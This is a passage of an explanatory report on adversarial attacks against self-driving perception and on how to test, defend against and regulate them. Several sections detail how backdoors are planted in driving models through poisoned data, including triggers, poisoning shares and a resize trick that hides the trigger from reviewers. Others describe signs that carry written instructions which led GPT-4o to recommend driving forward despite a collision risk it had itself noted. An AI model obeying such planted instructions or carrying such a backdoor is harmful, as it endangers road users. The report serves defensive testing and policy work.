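| Light | Pattern that steers left | Pattern that steers right |
|---|---|---|
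| Sunny | 32% | 19% |
| Cloudy | 0% | 26% |
| Dusk | 100% | 0% |

A tester who filmed only the left-steering pattern on cloudy days would have found nothing, however many frames they recorded. The average over all six combinations is about 30%, but an attacker would choose the most effective one, the left-steering pattern at dusk.

Engineers can do better by searching for the worst condition first and then repeating that condition 300 times. The repeated runs have to be new because a search deliberately concentrates on dangerous scenarios, so its own runs are not a random sample and the share that fail does not estimate any failure rate. Von Stein and colleagues kept the search separate from the measurement by running each finished pattern ten more times.

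Even after 300 clean runs in the worst known condition, a worse one may exist, and no formula gives the probability that it does. Testers can take some reassurance if several searches from different starting points find nothing worse, or if people who know the system well search for a long time and find nothing worse. But this is evidence of how hard they looked, so a test report has to describe the search for anyone to judge it.

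### What a red team adds

A *red team* is a group a company asks to attack its own product, under agreed rules that keep the testers and the public safe. The rooftop tests on four production cars were similar, except that the researchers were outsiders without access to the software. A manufacturer's own red team can be given the network, the details of every defence and a car whose internal signals it can record. This access saves the weeks an outsider would spend building substitute models, and it prepares the manufacturer for a leak of the design.

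People can also try attacks that a search program was not set up to explore. A search over sticker patterns would never have discovered that a man with a few traffic cones can trap a robotaxi. The rules should therefore set a goal, such as making the car stop in a live lane, rather than list permitted methods. They should also let the team attack the fallback, the remote assistants and the map, because an attacker would.

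The sticker test described earlier goes straight from simulation to a closed track. A red team can save track time by first printing the most promising patterns and discarding those that stop working in front of a real camera. It should also test on the track a few patterns that failed in simulation, because attacks that fail in an inaccurate simulator may still work on a real car. If the red team finds no working attack, the company has learned only that this team didn't find one with this budget.

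### What a test report should state

"The vehicle passed adversarial testing" means little without details of the test. The right-hand column below continues the earlier example of a driverless car that must stop for a stationary vehicle with a sticker on it. All the figures in that column are invented.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | What the testers knew about the models and defences | Everything, including the LiDAR check |
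| Budget | People, time, equipment and number of simulations | Three people, four weeks, 20,000 simulated approaches |
| Adaptive attempts | How the testers redesigned the attack after seeing the defences, including failed attempts | Six redesigns, of which two reached the track |
| Vehicle-level outcome | What the car did, with and without the attack | Collisions and stopping distances in 299 approaches for each pattern, and 299 with an unmarked dummy |
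| Conditions | Speed, light, weather, viewing angle and road | 50 km/h, dry road, morning, noon and low sun |
| Version | Software, sensors and map | Release number and sensor models |
| Validity | Which changes require a new test | Any new perception network, camera or fallback rule |

UniAda and the tests on the robots and the Audi are clear about what the attacker knows. They measure changes in steering, speed or predicted path, but none reports vehicle-level outcomes such as collisions or lane departures. That is reasonable for research on methods, but it would not be enough for deciding whether to put a car on the road.

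A company has a good reason to keep the successful patterns secret, since publishing them would help attackers. It could still publish everything in the table, or show the patterns to an outside assessor. Without the number of failed and successful attempts, readers can't tell whether the defence is strong or was only tested briefly.

### Testing again after an update

Because an update can invalidate a safety case, a company needs a quick way to repeat its attack tests. It can keep every pattern that has worked and replay it against each new release. This catches old weaknesses that have returned, but it can't establish that the new version is more robust.

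In the UniAda experiments, the models CILR and CILRS learned from the same dataset, and CILRS extends CILR with one additional output. Patterns calculated for CILRS still had a much weaker effect on CILR, but CILR was almost as vulnerable as CILRS when patterns were calculated for it directly. A company that replaced CILRS with CILR and replayed only its old patterns would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

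The search therefore has to run again on the new network. A manufacturer that releases software every few weeks can't repeat a four-week red-team exercise each time, but it can automate the simulated search and run it on every release. It can bring the red team back for events that would also trigger a review of the safety case.

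## Would these measures stop a backdoor or a written instruction in the road scene?

Pattern searches such as DeepManeuver look for weaknesses that a network has picked up by accident. Someone who can tamper with the training can add a weakness on purpose and choose the object that triggers it. Even without tampering, driving models that read text may follow an instruction written on a sign.

### How someone plants a backdoor

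An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. For example, a company that labels images for a car manufacturer could add a few mislabelled scenes that contain the trigger. The manufacturer would then train the backdoor into its own model. An attacker can also supply a finished model, which gives them control of the whole training process, and the buyer may never see the data.

Either way, the training minimises a sum of two losses:

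*L*(θ) = (1 − α) *L*_clean(θ) + α *L*_trigger(θ)

*L*_clean measures how far the model's outputs on ordinary scenes are from the correct ones. *L*_trigger measures how far its outputs on scenes with the trigger are from what the attacker wants. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. With poisoned data, α roughly equals the poisoned share of the dataset. The manufacturer then minimises the weighted sum without knowing that it includes *L*_trigger.

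Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, used this objective in a scenario where a dishonest supplier sells the model to a car company. When they dropped the first part of the objective and trained only on scenes with the trigger, the model recommended the attacker's action for at least 96% of normal images, which any routine test would expose.

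### From traffic cones to delivery riders

*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes the first physical backdoor in lane detection, which was triggered by two traffic cones. The team chose one upright and one fallen cone, close together beside the lane boundary, because they found no such arrangement in common driving datasets. They poisoned between 20 and 100 of 3,626 training images. The cones then turned the predicted direction of travel by 16 to 26 degrees on average, compared with about 3 degrees at most for detectors without the backdoor. In a road trial, a driverless test vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one and hit roadside trees.

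Later backdoors respond to less exact triggers. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses mud spots of any shape, on the road or on the lens. Because mud is common, it should also activate the backdoor by accident, which gives ordinary testing a better chance of finding it. *DETOUR* (2026) describes an object-detector backdoor that responds to an everyday object, such as a mug, at different sizes, positions and viewing angles.

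Ni and colleagues targeted vision-language models instead of lane detectors, training two of them to recommend sudden braking or acceleration when an object such as a football or a balloon came into view. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack meant to delay the model's answer instead of changing it. A faint reflection in the front camera image makes the model begin with an irrelevant story or a fake update notice. In one condition, the average answer grew from 177 to 229 words. If a model produced 50 words a second, the extra words would take about a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres.

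Two studies apply backdoors to newer driving models. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines graffiti on a wall with a question to the model in another language, such as Chinese instead of English. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacks a *world model*, a network that predicts the next few video frames and passes its prediction to a planner. In the poisoned clips, a delivery rider in yellow approaches for four frames and is absent from the next four. The model learned to predict an empty road whenever it detected such a rider, so the planner, which had trained only on clean data, kept driving.

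| Study | Trigger | Poisoned share | Success | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Two traffic cones | Under 3% | About 96% | Two driverless test vehicles |
| Ni and colleagues | Person with a red balloon | Attacker trains the model | 92% | 100 real photographs |
| Liu and colleagues | Faint reflection | 10% | 0% to 46% | Edited images |
| Wang and colleagues | Graffiti and a translated question | 10% | 90% | Edited images |
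| Shuai and colleagues | Delivery rider in yellow | 5% | 86% | Edited video |

All these success rates measure wrong model outputs. Only the cones misled a moving vehicle, and Han and colleagues give examples from those trials but no success rate. Shuai and colleagues count a success when the world model erases the rider and the planner fails to slow down, but no car followed the planned path. Their model without a backdoor failed the same way in 12.5% of cases, so the backdoor accounts for most, but not all, of the 86%.

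The success of the reflection attack depends heavily on the share of images poisoned. For the two reflections that Liu and colleagues tested at different poisoning rates, success was below 3% with 5% of the images poisoned and between 61% and 71% with 20%. These figures deserve some caution, because the paper gives identical results for the story and the update notice at every poisoning rate except 10%. The graffiti attack has a practical obstacle, because someone who paints a wall can't choose the language the car's software uses to question its model, though a passenger who talks to the car might be able to.

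A backdoor's trigger can be a pattern of movement as well as an object. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the way several nearby cars move triggers a sudden left turn. The tests covered five driving agents trained on recorded data. Backdoors also threaten vision-language-action models for robot arms. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes planting one in such a model by replacing five of its 500 training demonstrations.

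### Why ordinary validation misses a backdoor

A manufacturer normally accepts a new model if it does well on a large set of ordinary scenes, and a backdoored model can do very well on them. The poisoned model in the graffiti study did better than the clean one on most measures of answer quality. The poisoned world model also led to slightly more accurate driving paths on clean video than the clean one did.

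If a trigger appears in a fraction *q* of scenes, the chance that *n* independent test scenes contain it at least once is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a trigger appears in one scene in a million, a test of 100,000 scenes has a 9.5% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3 million scenes. Even if the trigger appears and causes a failure, engineers may not recognise it. If the model also fails in 0.1% of ordinary scenes, a test of 100,000 scenes will produce about 100 other failures, and the engineers would have to notice that the triggered one has a different cause.

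Testers can improve their odds of setting off a backdoor by inserting objects into scenes, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 1,000 kinds of roadside object, there are 499,500 pairs, and each pair can be arranged in many ways. A test with a row of upright cones would probably not have set off the lane-detection backdoor, which needs one cone on its side.

Some backdoors respond to more than their makers intend. The world-model backdoor also produced the full failure for 25% of riders in blue and 31% of yellow bicycles. A test set with plenty of ordinary cyclists might reveal these failures. But an attacker can reduce them by training the model to behave normally on inputs that closely resemble the trigger. The multi-vehicle study did this so that only the exact movements would activate its backdoor.

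### Keeping poisoned data and models out

*Data provenance* is a record of where each training sample came from, who labelled it and who has changed it since. Digital signatures let a manufacturer verify that nobody altered a file after the supplier signed it. They don't help if the supplier poisoned the file before signing it, so someone also has to check the file's content.

Suppose a reviewer checks a random 5% of the lane-detection images. If 20 images are poisoned, the sample has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and with 100 poisoned images the chance is over 99%. The reviewer would still have to recognise that a lane marked as bending the wrong way could be sabotage and not just sloppy labelling. Having a second company label the images independently would make wrong labels easier to find.

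Han and colleagues also designed a version that defeats this kind of review. The full-size image shows an ordinary road with correct labels and no cones. When the training software shrinks the image, a different road with cones appears, and the labels no longer match it. Reviewers would need to check the images after resizing, but Han and colleagues point out that resizing usually happens inside the training software, where a labelling company wouldn't check it.

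A buyer cannot inspect the training data when a supplier delivers only a finished model. The buyer can require the training data and code in the contract and repeat the training, but this is expensive for a small network and rarely realistic for a large vision-language model. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, sum up a multi-year programme on backdoors by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. They consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public data and pre-trained models it uses, and recommend provenance checks together with filtering during operation, continuous monitoring and a dedicated red team.

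### Searching a finished model

*Trigger reconstruction* works backwards from a model to the trigger. In the classic version, Neural Cleanse, the defender takes each class *t* that an image classifier can output and looks for the smallest patch that turns every image into that class:

min over *m*, *p* of Σ *L*(*f*((1 − *m*) ⊙ *x* + *m* ⊙ *p*), *t*) + λ|*m*|

The sum runs over a set of clean images *x*. The mask *m* determines which pixels the pattern *p* replaces, ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and λ sets the penalty for a large mask. If a 20-pixel patch is enough to produce "80 km/h" and every other class needs hundreds of pixels, someone has probably planted a backdoor for "80 km/h".

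According to Reese and colleagues, this was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, but it takes a lot of computing. The main alternative looks for statistical anomalies in the model's weights. It is much faster and works best on small models when the defender has reference models for comparison, but it is much less effective on large ones.

The published success rates come mostly from image classifiers. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports detection accuracies of 97% and 98% for two kinds of backdoor in classifiers of German traffic signs, which label photographs and don't drive. Han and colleagues could not apply Neural Cleanse to their lane detectors, because a lane detector outputs points along a line and has no classes for the method to check one by one. A defender could instead search for inputs that cause a dangerous output, such as "steer 20 degrees to the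 left", but the search would have to cover realistic objects and movements as well as patches. Reese and colleagues found that adapting a detection method to a new type of AI took significant work.

A search may also find a patch that works on a model with no planted backdoor. Reese and colleagues call such accidental shortcuts "natural Trojans". Whether a backdoor was planted or accidental matters when a car manufacturer decides whether to keep a supplier, but much less when it decides whether to release the model, since an attacker can use either.

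### Inspecting activations while the model runs

A trigger may leave traces inside a network even when the image looks ordinary. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, tested this on vision-language-action models for robot arms. Their defence has four steps:

1. It records the model's internal uncertainty, layer by layer, on a small set of clean scenes and sets a threshold for what is normal.
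2. During operation, it raises an alarm if a new scene exceeds the threshold.
3. It looks for a small image region, at most about 6% of the picture, that brings the score back to normal when covered.
4. It paints over that region to match the surroundings and passes the repaired image to the model. If it finds no such region, it switches to a safe fallback.

Without a defence, one of the two backdoors tested made the robot fail every time the trigger appeared. The defence cut this failure rate to 7% on average, with almost no loss of performance on clean scenes. Compressing the images or adding noise made no difference. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related clue in general-purpose models, where the trigger draws the model's attention away from the question's text. Its defence removes the suspicious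 parts of the image from the model's input.

Neither result comes from a driving model, and painting over a trigger could be dangerous on a road. Removing a sticker on a wall from the image does no harm, but if the trigger is a delivery rider, the repair would erase the rider, which is what the attacker wanted. A car should therefore use such a detector to raise an alarm and slow down, and leave the object in the image. Fu and colleagues don't guarantee recovery when a trigger is inseparable from the objects the robot is working with, or when the attacker designs the backdoor around the defence. In those cases they want the system to fail safely.

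### Removing a backdoor

*Fine-pruning* deletes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean data, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them, and then retrains the rest. It failed on the lane detectors because deleting a few neurons left the backdoor working, while deleting more ruined the detection of ordinary lanes. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a method that repairs selected channels in the layers connecting a model's vision part to its language part. This method preserves normal performance better than direct pruning.

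Retraining on clean data worked better for Ni and colleagues, cutting the success rate of their football trigger to almost zero with 3,000 images. They consider this impractical for a company that buys its model because it lacks the means to train one, but that seems too pessimistic for a manufacturer whose own fleet can collect 3,000 images in a day. The greater problem is that attackers can design a backdoor to survive retraining on clean data. INFUSE, the other backdoor in Fu and colleagues' tests, survives because it is placed in parts of the model that further training hardly changes.

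Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is an unsolved problem. If a manufacturer finds a backdoor in a model it bought, it is safer to discard the model and start again from one with a known history.

### Signs that a driving model obeys

A vision-language model can read a sign it has never encountered, such as a handwritten warning about a flooded road. This is one reason to use such a model in a car, but it also lets anyone show the car a printed message. The model may read the words correctly and err only in treating them as an instruction to follow.

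*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL2.5. In one experiment, the models chose actions for DriveLM, a driving agent that works through a series of questions about its camera images. The researchers digitally added signs to street scenes they had not used to design the signs. In another experiment, they printed the signs and placed them on or beside an obstacle in front of a small robotic vehicle. The table shows how often each model chose the attacker's action.

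| Test | Model | Without a sign | With a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, edited images | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
| DriveLM, edited images | InternVL2.5 | 33% | 51% |
| Robot, printed sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4% | 88% |
| Robot, printed sign on the obstacle | InternVL2.5 | 17% | 54% |
| Robot, printed sign beside the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4% | 93% |
| Robot, printed sign beside the obstacle | InternVL2.5 | 17% | 42% |

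GPT-4o drove better than the other model when there was no sign, but signs misled it more easily, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading. In one case it wrote that the robot could collide with something if it moved forward, but still recommended moving forward because the sign suggested it was safe.

The wording of the sign mattered more than its appearance. Signs in plain colours worked on GPT-4o in 66% of DriveLM tests in which the attacker wanted the car to proceed, and optimising the colours raised this to 84%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so bystanders may not understand the instruction.

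These results don't show how a production car would react. Both models are well behind the current generation, and neither was trained specifically for driving. The robot tests scored decisions on individual photographs. The only closed-loop test used a simulated drone, which landed on the wrong roof in 92% of runs even though its view of the sign kept changing.

### Which signs should a car follow?

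Burbano and colleagues explain why the obvious defences are inadequate. Filtering all text out of the image would also remove genuine warnings. Authentication works for a smart speaker that serves one household, but a public street has no fixed list of people who may give instructions. A road worker with a handwritten board has as much authority as a printed sign. Burbano and colleagues suggest filters that consider image and text together, extra safety training, and provable defences like those against patches, but test none of these.

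*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) presents a defence that compares text with the rest of the scene to decide whether the text is helpful or misleading. Its driving examples use edited photographs of real streets. In one, an unprotected model turned right because it misread an advertisement. A model can also pay too little attention to text. In another example, the user had asked the car to drive forward, and the unprotected model ignored a "Road Closed" sign, while the protected one stopped.

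A sensible rule would let unverified text make the car more cautious but never less. A sign could make it slow down or stop, but could not cancel braking for a pedestrian. This would prevent the most dangerous outcome in the robot experiments, but it would also make it easy to stop a car with a piece of cardboard, much as the man in Denver did with traffic cones. The car would also get stuck when a road worker legitimately waved it past a red light, and a remote assistant would have to resolve such cases.

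### Would hardening or fusion help?

Adversarial training offers little protection against a backdoor in the training data. It treats the attacker's labels as correct, so it may even make the wrong answer more stable. It is also poorly suited to written instructions, because it teaches a model to resist patterns that the model would misread but a person wouldn't, and both would read the sign the same way.

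Masking could work against a small trigger. PatchCleanser classifies an image repeatedly with different parts covered, and a backdoored classifier behaves normally when a mask hides the balloon. If the classifier passes the two-mask check on the same image without the balloon, PatchCleanser will return the normal answer.

The same logic would be harmful if a car used it to choose an action from the whole scene. Suppose the car approaches a genuine "Road Closed" sign. Most masks leave the sign visible and give "stop", but one hides it and gives "drive on". Adding a second mask doesn't change that answer, so the defence would choose "drive on". It would disregard a false "Proceed" sign in the same way, because it can't tell a genuine sign from a false one.

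Sensor fusion helps if the backdoor is in only one of several separate detectors. A red balloon may corrupt the camera network's output, but an independent LiDAR detector would still detect the person holding it. For lanes, a stored map or a GPS rule would be a better check, since a wrong lane prediction can lead over flat, empty ground where LiDAR would detect no obstacle. If the backdoor is in the network that does the fusing, or in an end-to-end model, extra sensors only supply more data to the compromised model. A written sign creates no conflict between the sensors' outputs, because the LiDAR detects a board and the camera reads the words on it.

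### Would a monitor step in?

A monitor that checks the planned action has an advantage because it doesn't have to identify why the action is wrong. If a model outputs a plan to accelerate towards a pedestrian, a simple rule about stopping distance will reject it, whether the cause is a balloon, a sign or an ordinary bug.

The monitor has to act early, though. If the model accelerates at 3 m/s² during the half second before the brakes act, the stopping distance from 50 km/h grows from 23 to about 27 metres, so a monitor that assumes constant speed would brake too late.

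A safety rule also needs its own information about the scene. In the world-model attack, a rule that relied on the same prediction as the planner would allow the plan, because the predicted road is empty. A separate LiDAR check for solid objects in the lane would detect the rider.

An independent monitor can miss harmful actions that look normal. A false sign might send a robotaxi down a clear side street, where every stopping distance is safe. A route check could flag the unexpected turn, but it would also flag a turn made for a genuine diversion sign. Monitors such as PercepGuard, which look for objects that move implausibly, would not flag a board on a post or a person holding a balloon.

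The delaying backdoor is the easiest to contain. Liu and colleagues suggest watching for unusually long answers and switching to a fallback, although they didn't test this. In a dual-system design, the faster planner could carry on if the language model misses a fixed deadline.

### Would testing find them first?

A test generator is guided by inputs that partly trigger a fault, and an exact backdoor responds only to its full trigger. Adding one or two upright cones changes nothing, so the search gets no signal that tipping one over would matter. Backdoors that also respond to similar inputs, like the one in the world model, give the generator more guidance. Replaying known attack patterns doesn't help with a trigger that nobody outside the attacker's circle has used.

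A manufacturer can at least test its own controls by having a small team plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the training data, or in a model that is not for release, and checking whether the reviewers, the detection software and the monitor find it. The TrojAI programme evaluated its detectors on models with planted backdoors in a similar way. The test could reveal a gap before a real attacker does, but finding the planted backdoor would only show that the controls work against similar triggers.

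Testing is much more useful against written instructions than against backdoors, because testers know what the attack looks like and can print it. Burbano and colleagues improved their signs using only the models' answers, and a manufacturer's red team could do the same with full access to the model. The tests should vary the wording, language, position and lighting, and measure what the car does. They should also include genuine signs, because a model that ignores all text would not follow any false instruction but would also drive past a real "Road Closed" sign.

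## What do regulations require, and do they cover attacks through the sensors?

A manufacturer can skip these tests unless a regulator requires them. That requirement could come from cyber security rules, which concern attackers, or from safety rules for automated driving, which concern how the car behaves. An altered stop sign could fall under either.

### What Regulation 155 asks of a manufacturer

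UN Regulation No. 155 is the main binding rule on vehicle cyber security. It was made under a 1958 treaty that the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers and that the EU, the UK, Japan and South Korea have joined. A government authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, and other treaty members that apply the same regulation accept the approval. In the EU, new cars have generally had to comply since July 2024.

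Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), an authority first certifies the manufacturer's cyber security management system, meaning the processes by which the company finds, rates and treats risks. The certificate lasts up to three years. The authority then considers each vehicle type, for which the manufacturer must:

- carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" that covers every threat in the regulation's Annex 5 "as well as any other relevant risk" (paragraph 7.3.3);
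- protect the vehicle against the risks it has identified, with proportionate measures (7.3.4);
- test before approval whether those measures work (7.3.6);
- detect and prevent attacks on vehicles in use, and be able to analyse attempted attacks afterwards (7.3.7);
- report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether the measures are still effective (7.4.1).

The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures on a real vehicle. It must focus on the risks that the manufacturer rated high in its assessment, though it may test others. If the manufacturer gives the sticker attack a low rating, the authority is therefore less likely to test it.

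The regulation sets no pass mark for these tests. Each authority chooses its own minimum performance levels and shares them with other authorities through a secure database, so outsiders can't easily find out what an approved car had to withstand.

### Does it cover an altered sign?

The UNECE regulation defines cyber security as the condition in which vehicles and their functions are protected from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A narrow reading excludes a sticker on a stop sign, because the sticker damages no component and alters no data inside the car. But the definition also protects the vehicle's functions, and perception is one of them, so a broader reading includes the sticker. The regulation defines a threat widely, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or a person, but it doesn't define "cyber".

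Annex 5 lists threats and corresponding measures. Most entries concern servers, communication channels, software updates and data. The table shows the closest entry for each kind of attack discussed in the earlier sections.

| Attack | Closest entry in Annex 5 | Listed measure |
|---|---|---|
| False satellite or vehicle-to-vehicle messages | Spoofing of messages by impersonation (4.1) | Verify that messages are authentic and unaltered |
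| Laser, radio or electromagnetic signals sent into a sensor | "Interference with short range wireless systems or sensors" (16.3) | Security controls on systems with remote access |
| Altered sign, adversarial patch or crafted object | None by name; the nearest is manipulation of the information a sensor collects (32.1) | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |
| Written instruction in the scene | None by name; the nearest is accepting information from an untrusted source, under communication channels (6.1) | Verify that messages are authentic and unaltered |
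| Poisoned training data or a backdoored model | None by name; the nearest is hardware or software that someone engineered to enable an attack (27.1) | Good practice in development |

The annex mentions "backdoors", but the term refers to hidden ways into a server. The duty to manage supplier-related risks is more useful against a poisoned model, since it could extend to a company that labels images or sells a trained network.

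Even where the annex names a threat, the listed measure may not help. Controls on remote access do not stop a laser aimed at a LiDAR, because the sensor has to accept light from outside. The regulation's general rule is that if a listed measure is insufficient, the manufacturer must find another appropriate one. The annex does suggest a more relevant measure, comparing data from different sources as sensor fusion does, but lists it under a different threat, the circumvention of monitoring systems.

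The best argument for including altered signs comes from an example in entry 32.1, in which someone uses a magnet to tamper with a sensor connected to the gearbox. The sensor correctly measures a real magnetic field, and the attacker needs no network access or malicious code. An altered sign affects a camera in much the same way. But the magnet has to be placed on the vehicle, while the sign stands on a public road, so the listed measure, preventing unauthorised access, makes sense only for the vehicle.

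Regulation 155 is better read as already requiring manufacturers to assess altered signs, crafted objects and poisoned training data, because their risk assessment must cover "any other relevant risk". Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on production cars' sign recognition and on full-size vehicles, so a manufacturer of driverless cars would struggle to argue that the risk is irrelevant. An authority must refuse approval if the risk assessment is not exhaustive.

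In practice, though, an authority can act more easily on a listed threat than on an unlisted one. If a manufacturer ignores a threat in Annex 5, the authority can cite the entry, and the regulation lists this omission as a reason to refuse approval. With an unlisted threat such as stickers, the authority has to think of the threat itself and then argue that it matters.

A 2023 dispute shows how much influence the list can have. *UN R155* (2023), a record by GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulations, describes SAE International's complaint about the example of false satellite messages. SAE's expert feared that manufacturers would have to authenticate satellite signals cryptographically before the technology was widely available. The British expert replied that the regulation mandates no technology. SAE's expert agreed, but said that an example can become a requirement in practice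 and that this had already happened to one supplier.

The list may soon change. In September 2026, the UN working group on vehicle cyber security invited its members to consider "a general refresh of Annex 5", according to minutes summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The group was also working on issues such as vehicles built by several manufacturers in turn, approvals for individual components and software identification numbers.

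### The UN rules on automated driving

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. The rules apply to Level 3 and above. The forum approved two versions with nearly the same technical content because the major car markets are split between two treaties.

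| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Members include | EU, Japan, South Korea | US, China, Canada |
| Legal effect | Binding on the members that apply it | A template for national rules |
| Start | 30 January 2027 at the earliest | No direct effect until a country adopts its own rule |

Regulation 185 was still formally a draft after the vote. In a notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object. The regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, and it enters into force the same day. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects it to take effect in January 2027.

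Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, describes the main requirements. A manufacturer must have a *safety management system* for controlling risk throughout development and use. It must also submit a safety case for an assessor to review, supported by results from simulation, test tracks and public roads. After launch, it must monitor its vehicles and report significant safety events. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

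The rules contain few fixed thresholds. In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted them said they rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the global regulation sets no single performance metric.

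### Where attackers fit in

The new automated-driving rules build on Regulation 155 for cyber security. Inside Global Tech lists cyber security capabilities among the technical requirements, and *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the security vendor AUTOCRYPT, describes the global regulation as consistent with the principles of Regulation 155. Neither summary mentions altered signs or crafted objects, though either may have left out a relevant clause. If the new rules leave attackers to Regulation 155, it is unclear whether they cover stickers, as it is for Regulation 155 itself.

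The human-driver benchmark offers a way to avoid this problem. A careful driver stops at a stop sign with a few stickers on it and doesn't brake for no reason on an empty road. A car that misses the sign, or brakes because a laser has caused a false LiDAR reading, has done worse than that driver, whatever the cause. An assessor could therefore ask about altered signs as an ordinary safety question, without deciding whether a sticker is a cyber threat.

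The weakness of this route is that a safety case can rest on averages. The European Commission's 2022 rule for fully automated vehicles suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A fleet that drives 200,000 hours a week, roughly the earlier estimate for Waymo, would take about a year to reach that many hours, so one fatal attack a year would use up the whole allowance. Before launch, however, the manufacturer has no data on attacks, and an analyst who assumes there will be none will calculate a reassuringly low death rate.

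An SAE proposal for the guidance on Regulation 185 could reinforce this tendency. Under the proposal, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a performance problem would count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed that it was. Frequency is a poor guide to the risk from a weakness that an attacker can exploit at will, as the exposure rating in a HARA shows. The drafting group's future topics include remote assistance, in-service monitoring and safety cases, but the summary lists nothing on deliberate interference with perception.

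The draft guidance also requires a car to have a strategy for detecting and responding to instructions, including written signs, from road-safety agents. A driving model that obeys such signs may also obey a false one. The guidance accepts remote intervention as a strategy, so the manufacturer doesn't have to let the model decide alone. A safety case should still explain how the system distinguishes an agent's sign from a prankster's.

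### Who has to show what?

In the EU, the manufacturer has to convince an approval authority that a vehicle meets the requirements. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets conditions for fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles in a predefined area. Its original text has one sentence on security, which requires protection from "unauthorised access" in accordance with Regulation 155, but someone who puts a sticker on a sign does not access the system.

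The rule's safety provisions are more useful because they cover hazards that arise without any system fault, including missed and false detections and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" by other road users. It is debatable whether someone who alters a sign counts as a road user misusing the system, but a missed detection is covered whoever caused it. The authority may also run its own tests of any performance requirement.

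The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that high-risk AI systems must resist. This requirement doesn't apply directly to vehicles that need type approval, but the Act requires the Commission to take such requirements into account when it writes later vehicle rules.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal safety standards, without prior approval. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. No federal safety rule specific to automated driving systems was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. Companies can apply for exemptions from existing standards, for instance to build a car without a steering wheel. Those standards don't include tests of how a vehicle's perception handles an attack.

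NHTSA's voluntary guidance is more explicit than Regulation 155 about attacks through the sensors. *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) advises manufacturers to consider altered road signs, false GPS signals, and the jamming and spoofing of LiDAR and radar. Unlike this guidance, recalls are binding. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over its internet connection. In principle, NHTSA could also treat a car that consistently misses altered signs as defective.

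The global regulation could change the US position. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that, after a vote in favour, each member is expected to start incorporating all or part of the text into national law, or to tell the forum in writing why it can't. Members can decide how much to adopt.

In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes authorisation depend on whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. This test again allows questions about attacks but does not mention them explicitly. A UK government paper includes a recommendation that the regulator for vehicles in use should promote good practice in cyber security and be able to use its safety powers where weak security makes a vehicle unsafe. Making one body responsible for both safety and security would avoid a gap between them.

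China took part in drafting the global regulation and is preparing a national one. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national version builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions. It is unclear from the meeting record whether any of these provisions concern attacks on perception.

### Would an incident report reveal an attack?

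Regulators in all these places rely partly on reports from vehicles in use. A report can reveal a physical attack only if the car records the event, some trace of the cause survives, and someone recognises that the cause was deliberate.

Many attacks would not meet the first condition. US reporting centres on crashes, and NHTSA is renewing it in a reduced form, which the agency describes as streamlining that sharpens the focus on safety-critical information. A robotaxi that brakes for a phantom object and hits nothing may not appear in the data. The traffic-cone incidents in Denver, none with a reported crash, became known through the police and the press.

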